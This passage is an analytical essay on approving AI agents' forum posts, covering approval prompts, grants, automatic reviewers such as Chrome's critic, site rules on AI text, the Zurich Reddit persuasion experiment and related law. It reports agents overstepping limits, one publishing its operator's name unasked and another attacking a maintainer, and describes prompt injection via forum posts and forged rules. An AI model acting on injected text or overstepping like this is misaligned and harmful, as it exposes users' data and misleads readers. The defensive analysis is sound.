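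With a plan, the user makes one decision before the work starts. This works well for limits the user can already judge, such as "reply only in these ten threads, once in each". In Claude's classic side panel, the plan names the websites Claude may use, and Claude must ask before visiting any others.

If the user approves only the plan for a set of forum replies, they never check the claims in those replies, and strangers' posts can influence the text after the approval. Devin, a coding agent, avoids this by asking the user to approve both the plan and the finished code change. An agent posting on a forum could likewise ask for approval of the plan at the start and of the finished replies before posting them.

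#### Grouping defined actions

An agent with ten replies to post can prepare them all and ask for approval once. This works only if every action is fully defined, so that the prompt can show each thread and the text to be posted there, and the approval covers exactly those replies. Small edits suit this approach better than replies. If the user has misspelled a part's name in 20 old posts, they can read all 20 corrections in less than a minute.

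A user who approves 20 edits at once gives less attention to each one. If each edit has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is. If the only choices are "Approve all" and "Refuse all", a user who spots one mistake may accept it to keep the other 19 edits, so each edit needs its own checkbox. In a batch of replies, the first ones may also go out of date while the agent writes the last.

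#### Grants limited by site and session

A grant lets the agent repeat a kind of action without asking again. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission system for agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. When a skill tries to do something sensitive, the user can approve the action once, approve it for the current session under the same constraints, or refuse. A browser could offer the same choices for each site.

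An expiry date matters because permissions tend to accumulate. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. By the end of August, Anthropic's guide to Claude in Chrome described a settings page where users can see which sites they have set to always allow and revoke access for individual sites. Users still have to remember to check that page, while permission granted for a single session ends automatically.

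ASU's grants are much narrower than permission for a site. Each grant covers one tool in one session for a limited number of uses. It fixes every detail of the action except amounts, which can vary up to a cap, and free text, which can vary up to a set length. This leaves little room for harm in a payment, because the payee can't change, but in a forum reply most of the harm would come from the free text. A grant that fixes the thread but not the wording would still let the agent publish a false claim or a private detail.

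Grants also make a careless approval more harmful, because it covers later actions too. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, the simulated approver accepted 30% of prompts without reading them, and offering a grant raised the success rate of attacks from 30% to 70%. For a simulated approver who read the prompts but overlooked some details, offering a grant lowered the rate from 20% to zero. On a forum, grants are best limited to actions with no free text, such as following threads or marking them as read.

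#### A delay before posting

The harness can also hold a finished reply for, say, 15 minutes, tell the user about it, and post it unless the user objects. Some email programs offer a much shorter version as "undo send". The delay has to happen before the forum receives anything, so that the reply remains a reversible draft until the time runs out.

Metere's design has a similar buffer, which holds changes until the software commits or cancels them, but only for reversible actions. Posts need approval, and the recommended default is to refuse if the person asked doesn't answer in time. A withdrawal delay instead treats silence as consent, so a user who is at lunch for an hour would come back to a published reply they had never seen.

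The delay also slows the conversation without guaranteeing that anyone has checked the text. It suits low-risk posts and edits, such as a thank-you or a spelling correction on a quiet wiki page, but not repair instructions or anything about a named person.

#### Choosing which prompts to keep

Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more careless with each prompt over a session of ten tasks. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about payment amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under this last rule involved actions it didn't cover. The ranking changed when they varied the assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off between keeping the approver attentive with fewer prompts and protecting more actions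 with approval.

Metere would remove approvals by testing skills in advance. A skill that has passed adversarial tests may carry out its declared irreversible actions without asking each time. Testing could establish that a skill posts only to the printer forum, but not that its future replies will be true.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate model or rule that allows, blocks or escalates each action the agent proposes. It can check every click in a 40-click task without getting tired and involve the user only when something seems wrong.

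#### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Parker describes the User Alignment Critic, a second model that Google built for Chrome to review the main model's actions. After the main model chooses an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and blocks it if not. The main model then gets feedback and makes a new plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

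The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, so a comment in the printer thread can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes the full reply and its destination, the critic could detect a serial number or an unrelated link. If it shows only that the agent wants to click a button on the forum, a harmful reply would look the same as a good one. In either case, the critic lacks the context to compare the reply with the thread it answers.

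A separate classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the main model works, and can stop actions based on malicious text. Parker acknowledges that it can't catch everything. Google says it measures how often test attacks succeed, but its account gives no error rates for the critic or the classifier.

#### Claude's automatic mode

The safety check in Claude's automatic mode looks for problems such as prompt injection and attempts to send private data elsewhere. It blocks what seems unsafe, and after repeated blocks Claude goes back to asking about every step. The checks also make automatic mode use more of the user's allowance than the other modes do.

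Anthropic's guide doesn't specify how much of the page the check can see. It reports that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check, but not how often they succeeded or what share of harmless actions the check blocks.

Both reviewers go back to the user after repeated trouble, but a false reply may cause none if it seems to fit the task and contains no obvious private data.

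#### How accurate are model reviewers?

Kodathala and colleagues measured how well 15 recent language models, including some from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, work as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models were general-purpose and all had the same short instructions, so the results don't give the error rates of Chrome's critic or Claude's safety check.

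| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A prompt created from the action itself | 98% | 16% |

Every model improved when it was shown the action itself, so the information a reviewer gets may matter more than the choice of model. This is also why the missing detail about Chrome's metadata matters.

The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. The test messages contained placeholders instead of real text, and 88 of the 103 refusals gave the placeholder as a reason. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

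A reviewer saves more prompts when it raises fewer false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 posts, ten of which are attacks, and the reviewer sends everything it would refuse to the user. If it catches 98% of the attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the other posts, the user would get about 168 prompts instead of 1,000. If it wrongly flags only 2%, the user would get about 30. However, the tests behind these rates covered attacks and didn't include sincere mistakes, such as a false claim that the user had tried a repair, which a reviewer often cannot recognise.

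### The case for human approval

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that people have to stay involved in decisions about an agent's safety. They reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April. Of the products, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit what the agent could access, and 14 let people write rules for it. None used software to automatically check the agent's actions against the user's original request, a method Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring.

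They give five reasons for relying on people:

1. Requests are too imprecise to serve as a standard for judging each action.
2. Some of the necessary information is missing from the request, and no model can supply it, however capable it is.
3. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that reviews it.
4. A direct statement of what the user wants is more reliable than a model's guess.
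5. Companies have independently chosen methods that involve people.

The best reason to ask before posting a forum reply is that only the user knows some of the facts, such as whether they have cleaned the roller. A better reviewer wouldn't know them either. A reviewer could also be misled. Chrome's design reduces that risk by keeping web pages away from the critic, but doesn't remove it, because the main model has read the strangers' posts and chooses the actions that the critic judges.

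The preference for direct statements makes sense for firm rules such as "never post on this site", which software can enforce without interpretation. A click on "Allow" is less reliable, because the user may only want to dismiss the box. The companies' choices are also weak evidence that human approval works, since a confirmation box is easy to build and understand, and it moves some of the responsibility to the user. The survey counted products that had approval prompts but didn't measure how many mistakes the prompts had prevented.

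#### Why the survey found no automated intent checks

The survey found intent anchoring in none of its 21 products, mainly because of which products it covered. Wang and colleagues' lists include Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding tool, and a Google kit for building agents, but not Chrome. Chrome's critic closely fits the definition of intent anchoring because it compares each action with the user's goal, and Google described it in December 2025, four months before the survey's cut-off date. The finding therefore applies only to the products surveyed.

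The lists also omit Claude's browser extension. By the end of August 2026, four months after the survey, Anthropic's guide included the extension's automatic mode, in which a safety check reviews each action.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how Wang and colleagues defined their categories. They counted a model that checks an agent's output against written rules as part of those rules, not as intent anchoring. At least one of the 21 products, CrewAI, used such a model. The count of zero for intent anchoring therefore doesn't mean that companies never use one model to review another.

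The automatic reviewers already in use weaken the claim that companies have settled on human judgement, particularly since Claude's extension now relies on an automatic check by default. They count less against Wang and colleagues' recommendation that models filter out the clear cases and leave the others to people. Chrome combines its critic with user confirmations in this way.

For forum posts, it is hard to decide which cases are clear. A reviewer can approve the searches and scrolls in the printer task, and ordinary software can confirm that a dictated "Thanks, that worked" matches the user's words. But a reply the agent wrote itself may look just as clear to a reviewer, even though it contains a claim that only the user can check.

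## Is the user's approval enough for the site and its readers?

If the printer user reads the agent's whole reply, confirms that it is true and clicks "Allow", the user has consented to the post. But only whoever runs the forum can permit automated posting there, and readers still haven't been told how much of the post came from a person.

Sites may also have separate rules about who operates an account and who writes the text. If the user dictates "Thanks, that worked" and an agent posts it, software has operated the account, but a person wrote the words. If the agent instead drafts a post and hands it off to the user to publish, this can satisfy a rule against automated posting but not a rule against machine-written text, however carefully the user has read the draft.

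### What four sites allow

The table shows how four large sites treat a post that an agent wrote and the account holder approved.

| Site | Is the post allowed? | Disclosure | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Not if it adds or rewrites article text; limited exceptions for copyediting and translation | The edit summary should mention the model | The account holder, or the operator of a bot account |
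| Reddit | Depends on the community | A label for automated accounts | The account holder, since Reddit removes accounts that break its rules |
| GitHub | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | The contributor, who may have to show that they understand the code |
| Stack Overflow | No | Doesn't make the post acceptable | The account holder, who can lose reputation points or face suspension |

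#### English Wikipedia

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on writing articles with large language models. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The earlier guideline prohibited only new articles that a model had written from scratch, while the new one prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still let a model suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. Translations from other language editions have separate rules.

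If an agent writes a new sentence about a printer for a Wikipedia article, the edit breaks the guideline even if the user has checked every word. Even with the user's approval, whoever adds the text still has to show that it complies. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the site's norms but isn't itself a policy, other editors can act on machine-written text without first finding a specific error.

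According to the same page, comments in discussions should express a person's own thoughts, and editors may strike or collapse obviously AI-generated ones. Repeated misuse can lead to a block.

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, required bots to have prior approval and a separate account clearly marked as automated. The operator had to repair any damage. The policy was more lenient towards "assisted editing", in which a tool helps with an edit but leaves the decision to the user. An agent that asks before every edit might qualify, but Wikipedia is more likely to treat it as a bot the faster it works, the more it edits and the less the human is involved. Wikipedia treats errors that an attentive person wouldn't make the same way whether a bot or a human made them, so a user who approved 200 edits without reading them could be blocked.

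An incident in March 2026 exposed a gap in these rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent, built with Claude and OpenClaw, that created several articles under its own account. Volunteers recognised the writing as machine-generated, and an editor blocked the account. Some editors doubted that the rule on bot-like editing was enough, because an agent can work at a human's pace and volume, as this one did.

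The agent had written on its user page that it took responsibility for checking its content, but this gave other editors nobody to hold to account. The agent later published the name of its alleged operator without being asked. Editors couldn't verify the name, and publishing it may have broken their privacy rules.

#### Reddit

Reddit's newest measures classify accounts rather than individual comments. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", which PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) summarises. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "App" label. Developers can register their accounts to receive it, and the labels began to appear on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

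Reddit may also ask a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it. TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026) quotes Huffman listing automation among the possible triggers and adding "hi, web agents". He expects such checks to be rare.

Neither measure suits a person who sometimes lets an agent write. The "App" label would be wrong for the posts the user writes alone, but without it readers couldn't tell that an agent wrote the others. The user would also pass the check, because there is a person behind the account. Huffman, quoted in Social Media Today, says his aim is that on Reddit "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not". When an agent writes a comment and the user approves it, readers would need to know both that a model chose the words and that a person accepted them.

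Individual communities can be stricter than Reddit as a whole, and some ban AI-generated comments.

#### GitHub

On GitHub, whether an agent's contribution is welcome depends largely on the project. Matplotlib, for example, requires a human who can show that they understand the new code, and a user could approve a pull request in one click without meeting that requirement.

Other projects, such as the OpenStreetMap website, are still working out how to handle pull requests that people generate with AI and submit with almost no effort. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) pointed out that an AI policy addresses people, unlike a file of instructions for agents, and that the people who put in the least effort are unlikely to read it. He had considered being stricter with pull requests that fail the project's automatic tests, but found that most AI-generated pull requests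 passed. Maintainers therefore can't tell from passing tests whether anybody has read the code.

#### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has the clearest rule. As of 29 July, its *Policy* (2026) bans all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer the user wrote. Its help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* requires contributions to be the user's own work or a properly referenced summary of someone else's. Moderators will probably delete anything else, along with the reputation points it earned, and may suspend repeat offenders.

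DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* gives some of the reasons for the ban, which dates from 2022. The site's users expect answers from people, and anyone who wanted an AI's answer could have asked an AI directly. Both reasons apply even when the answer is correct, so the person posting it can't address them by checking the facts.

### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of about 3.8 million people, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments there to test whether a language model could change people's views. The moderators told the community in late April 2025, after hearing from the researchers.

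The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, which cites the moderators and a draft paper. Ho (2025) gives the number of accounts as 13, while other reports refer to dozens. In some comments, the accounts claimed invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

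According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers said they reviewed the comments before posting them "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published." If that is accurate, every comment had the human approval that a confirmation prompt is meant to obtain.

#### Why review didn't answer the objection

The researchers reviewed the comments for harmful content, but the community objected because its members had come to argue with people and its rules excluded AI-generated comments. Review couldn't resolve that objection, since a comment would have broken the rule even with every factual error corrected.

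The reviewers presumably knew that no assault survivor had written the comments that claimed to come from one. They posted the comments anyway because they had decided that the research justified it, so approval fatigue doesn't explain their decision, and more careful reading wouldn't have helped. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email to the moderators in which the researchers admitted that they had broken the rule but argued that the topic was important enough to study "even if it meant disobeying the rules."

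The experiment deceived readers, and nobody had asked for their consent. Ho reports that one member felt violated. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. The university later told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

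A printer owner who approves one truthful reply does much less wrong than the Zurich researchers did, because the owner has a real account and a real printer and isn't experimenting on anyone. But if the forum bans AI-generated comments, the reply breaks the same kind of rule as the Zurich comments. And a reply that says "Cleaning the roller fixed mine" when that never happened gives readers an invented experience, as those comments did, whether the owner approved it carelessly or on purpose.

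### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company that doesn't want agents on its site can ask a court to keep them out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop through a customer's account. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) describe claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

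In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts to do so, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to agents. The court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and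 gets instructions back. The court concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from both the user and Perplexity.

The court held that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the access laws. It didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. The decision is also provisional, because it concerned Amazon's chance of winning, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented. Amazon told Engadget in August that it disagreed and was evaluating its next steps.

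#### How far the ruling applies to forums

A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat the printer user, rather than the company behind the agent, as the one who accessed the forum. That would make it hard for the forum to sue the company for unauthorised access. But the forum could still enforce its rules in other ways. The ruling is about two access laws, so it doesn't decide whether a user has broken a site's terms or require a moderator to keep a post or an account.

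The reasoning also depends on how involved the user is. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer worked largely unsupervised, according to its operator, so a court might find it harder to say that the operator accessed GitHub each time. Asking the user to confirm each post would strengthen the argument that the user is the one acting, but it would also make it harder for the user to blame the software afterwards.

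Posting on a forum also differs from ordering paper on Amazon because the forum's members may be relying on the writer's experience, while the order goes to a company that wants to sell paper. The dispute was between a shop and a software company, so the court had no reason to consider what such readers should know.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law requires disclosure to readers, but only for some texts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* describes the duty in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Someone who uses AI to generate or alter text and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

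The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. For text, the publication date determines whether the duty applies, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so a draft that an agent wrote in July needed a label if the user published it on or after 2 August without meeting the exception.

Most personal forum replies fall outside the duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. That exclusion covers the printer user, but not an employee of the printer company who uses an agent to answer questions about a fire risk. The fire risk would probably also count as a matter of public interest, because the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July define public interest broadly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public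 debate among the topics that count.

#### Could one click meet the exception?

William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* explains that the Commission expects a person to examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Superficial, formal or automated checks don't qualify. Clicking "Allow" is therefore not enough on its own. A user who does so two seconds after the reply appears has done a formal check at best, and an automatic reviewer can't do the work instead.

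But a user could also click approve after a proper review. Suppose the printer company's employee compares each statement with the service manual, corrects one and then approves the reply. The click looks the same as the careless user's, so the company would need other evidence of the review, such as the employee's corrections. William Fry recommends documented workflows with a named person responsible.

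Under the guidelines, any substantive change that AI makes after the human has signed off cancels the exception, so effect binding would help the company stay within it. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must also be publicly identifiable. An account name such as papertray_88 probably wouldn't be enough, but the company's name on the profile might be.

The exception covers only the Article 50(4) label. Under another part of the guidelines, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), makers of agents that deal with people while carrying out a task must design them to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. It isn't obvious how this applies to a forum reply that the user has approved, which might count as the agent's interaction with readers or as the user's own message. An agent that answers follow-up questions in the thread without approval is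 much more clearly interacting with readers.

### The case for treating approval as enough

Strict rules on AI burden some people more than others. A person who can't use a keyboard might dictate an answer and have an agent fill in the form and press Post. Someone who knows how to make a repair but writes poor English might ask the agent to translate. In both cases the user supplies the knowledge and decides to post, and readers may lose a good answer if the site forbids the help.

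Wikipedia allows some of this. Its information page lets non-native speakers use a model to check their grammar or translate unfamiliar words, though it recommends dedicated grammar and translation tools instead. Stack Overflow's rule against rewording has no such exception. MathOverflow, a related site for research mathematicians, has a narrower rule. Moderators will probably delete a post if AI produced its mathematical component, according to an October 2025 copy of the site's version of *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*. This leaves more room for help with the language while still protecting the mathematics that readers come for.

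Requiring disclosure can also do harm. An AI label may reveal that someone has a disability, or lead readers to dismiss a sound answer. Moderators can also wrongly accuse people of using AI. Wikipedia's guideline acknowledges that some editors naturally write like a language model, and it requires more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions.

A broader argument is that an approved post is the user's own speech. People sign letters an assistant drafted and give speeches someone else wrote, and others still hold them responsible for the words. On this view, a user who reads and approves a reply has made it their own, and how it was written is nobody else's concern.

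The argument is convincing about responsibility. A user who has approved a reply shouldn't be able to disown it because a model chose the words. The argument is also convincing for dictation and translation, where the user supplies the content. It is weaker when the agent supplies a factual claim the user can't check, because readers will assume the user has relevant experience, and adopting the claim doesn't give them that experience.

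A site also doesn't have to publish words just because the user owns them. A newspaper can refuse ghostwritten letters while agreeing that the person who signs one is responsible for it. Forums have a practical reason to do something similar. If a user spends 15 seconds approving a reply and 200 members each spend 30 seconds reading it, the readers have spent 100 minutes in total. A long-winded reply that a person wrote takes just as long to read, but the effort of writing limits how many replies one person can post, and an agent removes most of that limit.

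### Checking the rules before asking the user

An agent should look for the rules of the site and the particular community before it drafts anything. Otherwise the user may carefully approve a reply that a moderator deletes an hour later. What it finds determines what it should offer:

- If the site bans machine-written text, the agent can give the user its findings and the link to the thread, and the user can write the reply.
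- Where the site accepts such text but not automated posting, the agent can prepare a draft and let the user press Post.
- If disclosure is compulsory, the agent should add the required label before it asks, so that the user approves the reply and the label together.

Rules on a page are text from someone other than the user, so an attacker could forge them. But an agent can follow a restriction more safely than an instruction to act. If it obeys a forged "No AI posts" notice, one reply goes unposted, but if it obeys a forged rule requiring members to include their serial number, it could expose the user's private data. The agent should therefore obey restrictions and treat instructions to act as it would any other request from a stranger.

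On the many small forums that have no rule about AI, the printer user has to decide what readers need to know. A useful note would be: "An AI agent found this in an older thread and drafted the reply. I own this model but haven't tried the repair." Writing only "I used AI" wouldn't tell readers whether anyone has tested the repair.
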